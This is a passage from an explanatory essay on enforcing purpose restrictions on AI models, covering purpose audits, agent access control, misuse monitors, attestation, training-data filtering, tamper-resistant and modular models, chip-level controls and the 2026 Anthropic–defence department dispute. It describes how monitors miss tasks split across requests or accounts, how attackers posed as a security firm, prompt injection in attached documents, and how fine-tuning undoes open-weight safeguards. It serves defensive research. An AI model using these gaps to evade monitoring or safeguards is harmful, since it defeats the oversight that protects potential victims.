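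Google's change was more open and went further. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, it pledged not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. The pledge was in Google's published principles rather than its customer terms, so no customer's contract depended on it. Employees who had stayed because of the pledge had no claim against Google either.

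It is reasonable to let developers revise their policies, because models change quickly and a rule written for a chatbot may make little sense for a system that can operate a computer. Revisions can also tighten the rules. OpenAI's October 2026 update, published a month before it took effect, added the approval requirement for intermediaries. But nothing obliges a developer to justify a looser rule by comparing it with the old one, as the GDPR would require of a controller.

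A developer can change the restrictions for some customers without changing its public policy. Anthropic's policy allows it to agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the restrictions and safeguards adequate. Negotiations of this kind led to an open dispute with the US defence department in 2026. Readers can't tell from the policy which customers are bound by its ban on battlefield management.

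## Whether software can tell what a model is being used for

Even a developer that never changes its rules has to work out whether a request breaks them. Suppose someone asks a model to write a program that exploits a flaw in some accounting software. That person might be an engineer at the company that makes the software, or a thief who wants to break into its customers' systems. Both could type the same request, and the same answer would be most useful to both.

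*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a misuse detector built at the AI company Reflection AI. The paper treats developing a patch as always harmless and stealing credentials as always harmful. But it counts techniques such as penetration testing and network scanning as harmful only when used for a malicious purpose, so recognising one of these techniques isn't enough to identify misuse.

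### Purpose as part of a plan

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes an exact definition, under which an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose, even if the plan fails. A doctor who orders a scan that reveals nothing still ordered it to reach a diagnosis.

They checked the definition against the answers of 187 people, who read stories about a hospital whose rule is to share patients' records with outside specialists only for treatment. When a case worker shared a record to treat the patient and the treatment failed, 95 per cent said the worker had obeyed the rule. When the worker shared it only to cut costs and the treatment succeeded, 71 per cent said the worker had broken the rule. The stories stated the worker's plan, which may have nudged people towards answers that fit the definition.

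To make the definition testable, Tschantz and colleagues describe the situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions one after another when chance affects the results. It has five parts:

- a state, *s*, which is the situation at a given moment;
- an action, *a*, which someone can take in that state;
- a probability, *t*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), that the action leads to the new state *s′*;
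- a reward, *r*(*s*, *a*), which measures how far the action serves the purpose;
- a discount factor, *γ*, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards worth less than earlier ones.

The value of taking an action and then following the best plan is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × Σ *t*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × *V*(*s′*)

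Here *V*(*s*) is the value of the best plan from state *s*, which equals the highest *Q* of any action available there. The auditor builds this model for the permitted purpose and checks each logged action against it. If an action's *Q* is below *V*, no best plan for the permitted purpose would include it at that point, so the auditor treats it as evidence of a breach. A second check catches pointless actions taken after the job is done, when someone pursuing only the permitted purpose would have stopped.

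### A log with three actions

Suppose a company's licence allows it to use a model only to patch its own software. The log begins with a suspected flaw. An employee asks the model to write an exploit for it, then disguise the exploit so that security software misses it, then write a patch.

The auditor gives a reward of 10 for patching a confirmed flaw but only 5 for patching a suspected one, because the engineer would have to guess what was wrong. The other actions earn no direct reward. The discount factor is 0.9. Writing the exploit has an 80 per cent chance of confirming the flaw, and otherwise shows that there is nothing to fix.

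Once the employee has confirmed the flaw, patching it immediately is worth 10. Disguising the exploit first delays the patch by a step, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. One step earlier, writing the exploit is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 7.2, which is more than the 5 for patching without confirming the flaw.

The auditor can repeat the calculation for someone who wants to attack other companies that run the same software. For this person, an attack with a disguised exploit might be worth 10 and one with an undisguised exploit might be worth 4. Patching the company's own copy only delays the attacker.

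| Logged action | Value for patching | Best possible for patching | Value for attack | Best possible for attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write exploit | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.48 | 6.48 |
| Disguise exploit | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Write patch | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Writing the exploit is consistent with either patching software or planning an attack, but disguising it is consistent only with the attack. If the model of the situation is right, the auditor can therefore conclude that the employee was not planning solely to patch software.

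### What the audit can't prove

If the log had stopped after the first request, the auditor would have found nothing wrong. The same log could have come from an engineer or from a thief who disguised the exploit with another tool. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability". They consider compliance practically impossible to prove, because some forbidden purpose will usually explain the same actions.

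They think this matters little, since a person whose actions all fit the permitted purpose is at least behaving as if they obeyed the rule. That is fairly reassuring when a doctor sends a record to a specialist because the patient needs it, but less so when a customer obtains an exploit, which they can use elsewhere, where the developer keeps no log.

When a rule forbids a purpose, the test is reversed. The auditor concludes that the customer obeyed a ban on attacks if no best plan for an attack would produce the log. In the example, an auditor with the full log would wrongly clear the employee, because an attacker with no other purpose would have skipped the patch. Anyone who pursues two purposes at once, or adds a pointless step, could escape in the same way. The audit would therefore work better with a licence that names a permitted use, but developers' use policies mostly list forbidden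 ones.

The test can also raise false alarms. If the auditor had valued patching blind at 8 instead of 5, writing the exploit would have failed the test too, and every careful engineer would look suspicious. Tschantz and colleagues admit that their method holds people to an unrealistically high standard of planning, and that the auditor has to know what else the person could have done. On their laptop, each audit in a hospital simulation with 16,250 states took about four to seventy minutes. Computers are faster now, but a model that can write almost any program gives its users far more options than the simulated doctor had.

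### When people declare their own purpose

Earlier systems asked people to state a purpose so that the software didn't have to infer one. In *Hippocratic Databases*, Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002) designed a database for an imaginary online bookshop. It stores each customer's data with the purposes the customer has agreed to, and staff must label every query with a purpose. The database checks whether the employee may use that label to see the requested fields, and hides the records of customers who haven't agreed to that purpose.

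Mallory, a dishonest employee in customer service, can't get card numbers this way. But customer service needs email addresses to answer questions about orders, so Mallory can label a query "purchase" and ask for everyone's. Agrawal and colleagues add a detector that compares each query with past ones. If customer service normally looks up only open orders, and fewer than 1,000 records a day, Mallory's query will stand out. The detector might miss a more patient thief who copied a few hundred open orders a day, because it measures how unusual a query is.

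*Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) arranges purposes in a tree, so permission for direct marketing also covers narrower purposes such as emails about special offers, unless a prohibition overrides it. Users still state their own purpose, and the system checks whether their job allows them to claim it, sometimes with further conditions such as office hours. This check can block a warehouse worker who claims a marketing purpose, but a marketer who passes it could still sell the customers' addresses.

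Another approach attaches the rules to the data. *Sticky Policies* (Pearson and Casassa Mont, 2011) describes a scheme under which a hospital could send out an encrypted record with a policy that allows only research teams to use it and requires them to delete it after three years. To get the key, a recipient must promise a trusted third party that it will comply. The third party may also check the recipient against a blacklist or inspect its systems. It records the promise, which helps an investigator if something goes wrong.

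This is stronger than a flow-down clause in a model licence, because nobody can read the data without first dealing with the policy. Once recipients have decrypted the data, though, they can ignore the policy. *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies* (2013) criticises research for treating purposes "mostly as opaque labels". Software can use a label to select which rule to apply, but it can't check whether the label is true. The attackers who told Claude that they worked for a security firm exploited the same weakness.

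### Limiting what an agent can reach

AI agents are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email, databases and web browsers. Because they act through tools, a company can control some of what they do without knowing anybody's motives.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a short-lived "intent certificate" that limits an agent to what the user has just asked for. If the user asks for a summary of this month's records, the agent gets a tool for reading them but not one for exporting them, even if the company's general permissions allow both. If an attached document contains an instruction to export everything, the system blocks the export, because only the user's own message can authorise it.

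In 306 trials with real language models, the combined system completed no unsafe actions. It wrongly accepted some unsafe requests, at rates between 9 and 27 per cent, but only as drafts that it had not carried out. Zhu and Wang could eliminate these errors only by making the agent much less useful. They define intent as only what the user expressed, so the certificate protects users from an agent that makes mistakes or is tricked, but does much less to protect a developer from a user who asks for something forbidden in innocent words.

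Other designs restrict access without considering intent. A browser agent checking one appointment can normally see the whole calendar page, whereas *AC4A* (2026) grants permission for particular resources. *AgentBound* (2025) similarly limits agents' connections to outside tools, and reports blocking a broad range of known attacks with negligible delay.

For the company with the patching licence, this may be more useful than an audit. An agent that can reach only the company's own test server can't attack anyone else's, whatever its user wants. But the method works only when the permitted and forbidden purposes need different tools or data, and a user can still copy an exploit out by hand. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that checking every operation is hard because one action may affect several tools, other agents and outside services.

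### Judging many requests together

Twenty requests may reveal a purpose that a single request does not. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for rapid shifts within a session, such as a user moving from general questions to sensitive data.

Alfano and colleagues built a detector that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text, and takes earlier messages into account. When set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless validation conversations, the detector caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages. A separate language model that read the text caught 72.7 per cent. The detector reduced the main model's output speed by 0.6 per cent when it ran on an extra chip.

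These results are strong, but the researchers used another AI model to identify harmful passages and left a passage unlabelled when that model could not classify it. The scores cover only labelled passages, so they provide little evidence about requests as ambiguous as the engineer's exploit.

Monitors also tend to flag a harmful purpose at the wrong moment. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 conversations, including some in which a user had split a harmful task into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. Given one harmful and one harmless conversation of this split kind, the monitors that judged the agent's actions would rank the harmful one higher about 95 per cent of the time. But all the monitors were poor at raising their first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion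 of the task. In one conversation, the agent committed at message 25 to sending a fraudulent email, and at message 68 it sent stolen data to the attacker. An alarm needed to come between those messages, when there was evidence of misuse but the data had not yet been sent.

Attackers can also spread a task over several accounts. Anthropic uncovered the attack on about thirty organisations by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) automate that work in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score, and their system groups the request with similar ones from other users. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model examines its most worrying conversations together. The system adds almost no delay for about 99 per cent of traffic.

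Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81 to 87 per cent of attacks, compared with 75 per cent for an ordinary monitor at a similar false-alarm rate. At a hundred to one, the system caught 65.8 per cent and the ordinary monitor 55 per cent. Both refused 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations, or about 400 in a test with 27,200. The system's advantage narrows further as harmless traffic grows.

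The test shows that pooling evidence helps find hidden hacking. Because the harmless traffic came from ordinary coding and web tasks, the test does not show that pooling can distinguish an engineer who writes an exploit from a thief who writes the same one.

### Proving which application is calling

A developer could also use attestation to check the program that sends the requests. Attestation is a cryptographic proof, produced by hardware, of what software a machine is running. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the processor runs the software in an isolated area that even the machine's operating system can't tamper with. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code and signs a report containing it. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved version. The proof is only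 as reliable as the hardware, its manufacturer and the list of approved versions.

Recent designs mainly use attestation to reassure a service's users. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) applies it to the routers that pass requests between users and models. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses it to prove that a particular safety check ran on an agent's answer.

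A developer could instead accept requests only from an approved application. The patching company's application might take code only from its own repository and return only finished patches, keeping any exploit inside the isolated area. An altered copy or a reseller's program would have the wrong fingerprint. This would add a technical check to the approach of attaching a purpose to a product when the underlying model has none.

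*The Proxy Knows Too Much* warns, however, that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". Someone would still have to inspect the application, and an employee could put another company's code in the repository. If the application lets people type whatever they like, an inspector can learn almost nothing about their purpose from its fingerprint. Attestation therefore suits narrow products, such as a hospital's tool for sorting emergency patients, much better than general chatbots.

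### The cost to users' privacy

Better evidence of purpose usually requires more detailed records of what people do. Under the method of Tschantz and colleagues, the auditor must consider every sequence of actions that could have produced the log. If the patching company's log recorded only "three requests for code", the auditor could not tell disguising an exploit from writing a patch, and would find no breach. Recording less protects the employee's privacy and the company's secrets, but it leaves more possible innocent explanations for what a thief did.

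Monitoring across accounts is more intrusive, because it compares each person's conversations with those of strangers. In the system Brown and colleagues designed, an innocent user's conversation may come under review because it resembles other people's suspicious requests. The monitor also has to store conversations long enough to connect them. Biega and Finck cite simulations in which recommendation systems worked well after discarding older data, but a misuse monitor that did the same could miss an attacker who worked slowly.

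The stored conversations could themselves be subject to function creep. A developer that keeps them to catch hackers might later want to train a model on them, and police might ask for them, as they did for Singapore's contact-tracing data. The developer would need to state why it keeps the conversations, restrict who can see them and set a date for deleting them.

Some designs reduce the conflict between monitoring and privacy. An activation detector can score a conversation as it happens without anyone storing the text, and attestation lets a developer check a program instead of reading everything its users write. But if the text isn't stored, a customer whom the detector wrongly flags may have no record to use in challenging the decision.

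## Limits built into model weights and chips

Developers can't monitor how people use a model once they have downloaded its weights. A developer might instead publish a model that never learned a dangerous ability and would be expensive to train to do it, or one that runs only on approved chips.

People have already undone the safeguards in many open-weight models. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues accept that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard. At best, a developer can hope to make harmful retraining too burdensome to be worthwhile while keeping most of the model's useful abilities.

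### Leaving material out of the training data

The simplest approach is to leave a subject out of the model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that might help someone make a biological weapon, training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They measured how much the models had learned about it with multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless topics.

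Their filter had two stages. Software first searched each document for terms drawn from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90 per cent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed the filter. A small classifier then scored the rest and discarded those above a threshold. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the term search had flagged, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.

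The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still substantially resisted learning it after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (rounds of adjustments to the weights) on about 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). That was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

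The 10,000 steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues think the material may be a bigger obstacle than the computing, since the dataset and test questions they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to compile. Their view is plausible for biological weapons but much less so for a subject with good textbooks.

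Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that when O'Brien's filter caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents was less effective, with an equivalent fraction of about one thirtieth.

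The token-filtered model did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology, but the researchers noticed no loss in other subjects. Filtering worked better as the models got larger, but DeepSeek-V3 has more than 350 times as many weights as the largest model they trained.

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a research abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. They could prevent this by adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. But no model they tested resisted a combination of supplied documents and further training. Casper and colleagues add that one attempt at filtering, applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective, so the details of the filter probably matter a good deal.

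### Training a model to resist retraining

Most developers would prefer a safeguard they could add to a model they already have. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson and Mitchell, 2022) proposed "task blocking", which means training a model to stay good at desirable tasks but be hard to adapt to harmful ones. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

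Their method rehearses the attack during training. The algorithm fine-tunes the model on restricted material for 64 steps, checks how the attacked model behaves, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Over many rounds, it tries to minimise:

*λ*₁ × average of *D*(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*₂ × *K*(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the weights and attack(*θ*) for the weights after a simulated attack. *D* is high when the attacked model makes confident predictions about restricted text. *K* is high when the protected model has lost some of its ordinary ability. The two *λ*s set how much each goal counts. For biology and cybersecurity, the researchers made resistance count four times as much as ordinary ability.

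They then tried up to 26 different attacks, each lasting 500 steps by default. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly, where guessing would score 25%.

| Restricted subject | Restricted questions, no safeguard | Restricted questions, safeguard after attacks | Other questions, no safeguard | Other questions, safeguard before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
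| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

This was a big improvement over RMU, an earlier technique for making a trained model forget a subject. RMU had lowered the biosecurity score to 31.2, but the attacks raised it back to 64.9. But the new safeguard lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which few developers would accept in a model that has to compete with others.

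In later tests by other teams, however, the method struggled against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Casper and colleagues, who include one of the method's developers, find that researchers who invent a safeguard often report that it withstands thousands of examples or more, but even the best methods have lasted only several hundred steps when other people attack them. Thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful retraining before release.

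The filtering results deserve some of the same caution, because O'Brien's team ran the attacks itself. But Rathi and Radford also found filtered models harder to retrain than models treated after training, and so did Shilov and colleagues. Tse and colleagues rank filtering among the most durable defences now available for open-weight models.

### Tying a model to one kind of data

Non-transferable learning sounds closer to purpose limitation, because it restricts where a model works. The developer chooses an authorised domain, meaning a particular kind of data, and trains the model to perform badly elsewhere. *Non-transferable Pruning* (2024) gives the training objective as:

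*L* = *L*ₛ + *R*ₜ

*L*ₛ measures the model's errors on the authorised domain, and *R*ₜ penalises it for being useful on a forbidden one. *Non-Transferable Learning* (2021) tested this approach on image classifiers. In the most extreme case, a model trained on one set of digit images scored 14.7 per cent on another set, compared with 97.0 per cent after ordinary training. The researchers also added a small patch to the authorised images, and the model then worked well only on authorised images with the patch.

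The hospital in the earlier examples could try this by training its depression detector to work on recordings made in consulting rooms and fail on telephone calls. The insurer then couldn't run it on its hotline, but the hospital's own doctors couldn't use it for telephone appointments either, and an employer could still use it in a quiet interview room. Adding a hidden signal to the hospital's recordings might work better, until someone gave the signal to a buyer. A detector might be able to identify where a recording came from, but it can't identify from the recording why someone wants a diagnosis.

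A buyer might also retrain the detector. *Non-transferable Pruning* criticises earlier studies for mostly testing models as released on forbidden data and neglecting what happens after fine-tuning. An insurer with thousands of recorded calls would be well placed to fine-tune the detector.

### Putting a capability in a removable part

A developer may want to keep a capability for vetted customers and leave it out of the public version. With filtering, it would have to train a separate model for each version. Some researchers have therefore tried to gather a capability into one part of a model that the developer can delete or switch off.

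*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an early test in which researchers directed what a model learned from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into a small reserved part of the model. They then removed that part. Even after a little retraining on virology, the model's prediction error was 0.182 higher on hazardous biology text but only 0.032 higher on general text.

Shilov and colleagues refined the procedure. When the training text is about the restricted subject, the algorithm adjusts only the reserved weights. When the text is clearly harmless, the algorithm switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model is trained to work without them. When it is unclear which kind of text it is, the algorithm trains all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

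The researchers used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge to the normal level took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 13 million for a model treated with RMU. A model trained on strictly filtered data also took 92 million tokens, but the filter had removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well as biology. The new method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6 per cent. Its main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates mistakes in labelling. Once the reserved part of the model has specialised in biology, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled biology articles.

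Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put several removable modules into one model. In each layer, the model adds the output of a core, *E*₁, to the outputs of the modules:

output = *E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*x*) + …

The core is always on. Each *m* is 1 if the developer switches that module on and 0 if not. In the main test, a model with 800 million weights had four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Four switches give sixteen possible versions from one training run. The five versions tested performed about as well as five separately filtered models, which took five times as much computation to train.

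The measure of how much of a subject remained was the share of its training an ordinary model needed to predict text on that subject equally well. A lower figure means more thorough removal. When half of the training data had no labels, the figure was 60 per cent for subjects whose modules were off and 85 per cent for filtered models. Much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary English, so the 60 per cent doesn't mean that the model kept most of its virology.

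Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion weights and measured how well they predicted text rather than what they could help someone do. Tse and colleagues describe this line of work as demonstrated only at small scale. If the method works in larger models, a developer could publish the core and host the complete model for vetted customers. The public version would lack the capability itself, so a clever prompt could bring out much less. Claude Fable, by contrast, relies on safeguards around the same model as Claude Mythos.

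### One skill, two purposes

These methods remove capabilities, while purpose limitation restricts how people use the capabilities that remain. The difference matters most for capabilities that have both good and bad uses.

The engineer and the thief from the earlier example both want an exploit for the same accounting software. Purpose limitation would permit the engineer's use and forbid the thief's, but both uses rely on the same weights. The developer can either help neither of them by deleting the cybersecurity module before publishing the weights, or help both by leaving it in.

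Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on research papers covering the whole subject, so switching it off removed knowledge of defence as well as attack. They acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one. Casper and colleagues also say it is an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive security.

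A developer could try to remove a narrower set of skills. Disguising an exploit did nothing to help the company with a patching licence in the earlier example patch its software, so a developer might remove that skill and keep the ability to find flaws. But a model that understands software well might work out from harmless material how to disguise an exploit. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers can't yet predict when models will learn dangerous capabilities in this way.

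Hosted models offer a partial solution. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model without dual-use knowledge and connect it to a restricted reference library only when serving a trusted user. The engineer's company could then have access to the library while it tested its software. This approach uses the filtered model's ability to learn from supplied documents, which is a weakness in an open-weight release. The developer would control who has the knowledge and when, but a dishonest employee at the engineer's company could still misuse it.

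Some developers give defenders a head start instead. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, citing dual-use risks, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners evaluated it first, broader access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The partners may have had time to fix some flaws before attackers got the model, but after publication everyone had the same capabilities.

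Many of the uses that worry data protection scholars require no specialised knowledge. To rank job applicants, a model needs to read, summarise and compare, which it learns from almost everything in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. They found it much less promising against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. The depression detector is an even harder case, because the hospital can't remove its only skill and still have a detector.

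Removing a capability makes most sense when very few people have a legitimate need for it, as with detailed knowledge of biological weapons. Unlike a licence or use policy, removal doesn't depend on anyone detecting or punishing breaches. The developer also can't restore the capability to copies it has already published just by changing its policy.

### Chips that check what they run

Large models need powerful chips, so developers could also build the restriction into the hardware. A developer could encrypt a model's weights so that only particular secure chips can decrypt and run them, a method Casper and colleagues call hardware locking. This would stop a customer from running a copy on other machines, but people who had to buy special hardware could not use the model as freely as an ordinary open-weight one. Locking also can't restrict models whose unencrypted weights are already public.

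A locked model can still be used for the wrong purpose. *Non-transferable Pruning* points out that an authorised user with the key to an encrypted model has full access and can misuse it. If the hospital sold the insurer a licensed chip along with the detector, the insurer could screen its callers without breaking the lock.

Two other designs would keep the developer involved each time someone used the model. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so the developer could publish an encrypted model and keep the ability to prepare requests for it. Casper and colleagues say that existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, far too few for a leading chatbot. Alternatively, the developer could publish most of the model and keep a few layers on its own server. This slows the model down because data has to travel back and forth. Attackers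 can also easily reconstruct the missing layers if those layers are a small part of the model. Under either design, the developer would not learn what a customer did with the answers.

A more ambitious proposal would let chips enforce rules about many kinds of work. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the main parts. A "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip and check its work against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. In one design, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so it could block jobs that broke the rules. The paper also considers changing the firmware (built-in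 software) of existing chips or adding parts to them, which would be quicker than designing new chips but probably easier to defeat.

A system like this could check that a model had a valid licence or that a training run stayed below an agreed size. A rule about purpose would be much harder to write, since the detector performs the same calculations on a patient's voice as on a job applicant's. At most, the chip could use attestation to require an approved application. The rules are also meant to be updatable, so whoever controlled the updates could loosen them. The choice of controller, which might be a manufacturer, a government or a group of governments, would therefore matter as much as the engineering.

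Nvidia has already sold chips designed to detect and limit a particular use. In February 2021 it announced that its GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run it at about half speed, so that more cards would go to gamers. The following month, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit on some machines, and by May 2022 a mining company was offering software that removed it from most of the affected cards. Mining was unusually easy to recognise because it repeats one distinctive calculation, whereas a language model does much the same arithmetic whatever people ask it to write.

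Current data-centre chips, including Nvidia's H100, support attestation but do not block unlicensed models. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips by destination and buyer, and sometimes by intended use, but officials enforce them through licences and investigations rather than through the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported chips to verify their location. Location checks might reveal that someone had smuggled a chip into a forbidden country, but not whether someone in a permitted country was using a chip to help treat patients or to help price their insurance.

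## Use restrictions when the customer is a government

The US military runs AI models on classified networks that outsiders can't enter. A developer that supplies one of these models can't read requests, refuse them or close an account, so it may lose most of the advantages of hosting and has to rely on its contract. The government can also do things that no company can, such as banning other firms from using a supplier in their defence work because it refused to change its terms.

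The best-documented test of such a contract is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Two lawsuits made public many of the negotiating emails and internal memos.

### What Claude Gov's terms allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the defence department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. The terms of use were looser than Anthropic's commercial policy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, the terms permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous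 warfare, in which a weapon could identify and attack a target without human involvement.

Lin found it undisputed that these terms were "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically and couldn't directly see what the department did with the model. Claude Gov does record risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software that produces them can't block anything. Once a model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. It can only supply a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it.

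Anthropic was therefore in a weaker position than Microsoft, which could at least tell from its own records how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using. If officials had used Claude Gov to monitor millions of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist or a whistleblower, if at all.

The arrangement initially suited both sides. The department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Lin found that officials did not regard the restrictions as a security risk during this period.

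### The demand for any lawful use

An any-lawful-use clause lets a government customer use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the developer's use policy prohibits. The department asked for one in autumn 2025, while discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told officials to include any-lawful-use language in every contract for AI services.

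Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who was handling the talks. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because Claude couldn't yet operate them reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He objected to mass surveillance because AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that legislators had not anticipated when they wrote the existing law. Better models could eventually resolve the first objection, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

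Michael also disliked how the restrictions would work in practice. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike it. Michael later described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict the department's operational decisions beyond the use policy.

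Anthropic and the department also quarrelled over the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record said that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about its technology's role. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to fear that Anthropic might disable its software. The record doesn't show what the executive's concerns were. But a developer that can't see how a customer uses its model has to ask, and it will ask less often if the customer treats questions as a threat.

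### The deadline and the two designations

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but demanded that the company accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats don't fit together well, since the second implies that the government needs a model the first treats as too dangerous to use.

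Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the defence department. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would bar a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for any purpose.

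Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth relied on two laws, which define a supply chain risk differently and led to cases in different courts:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure on defence technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
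| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |

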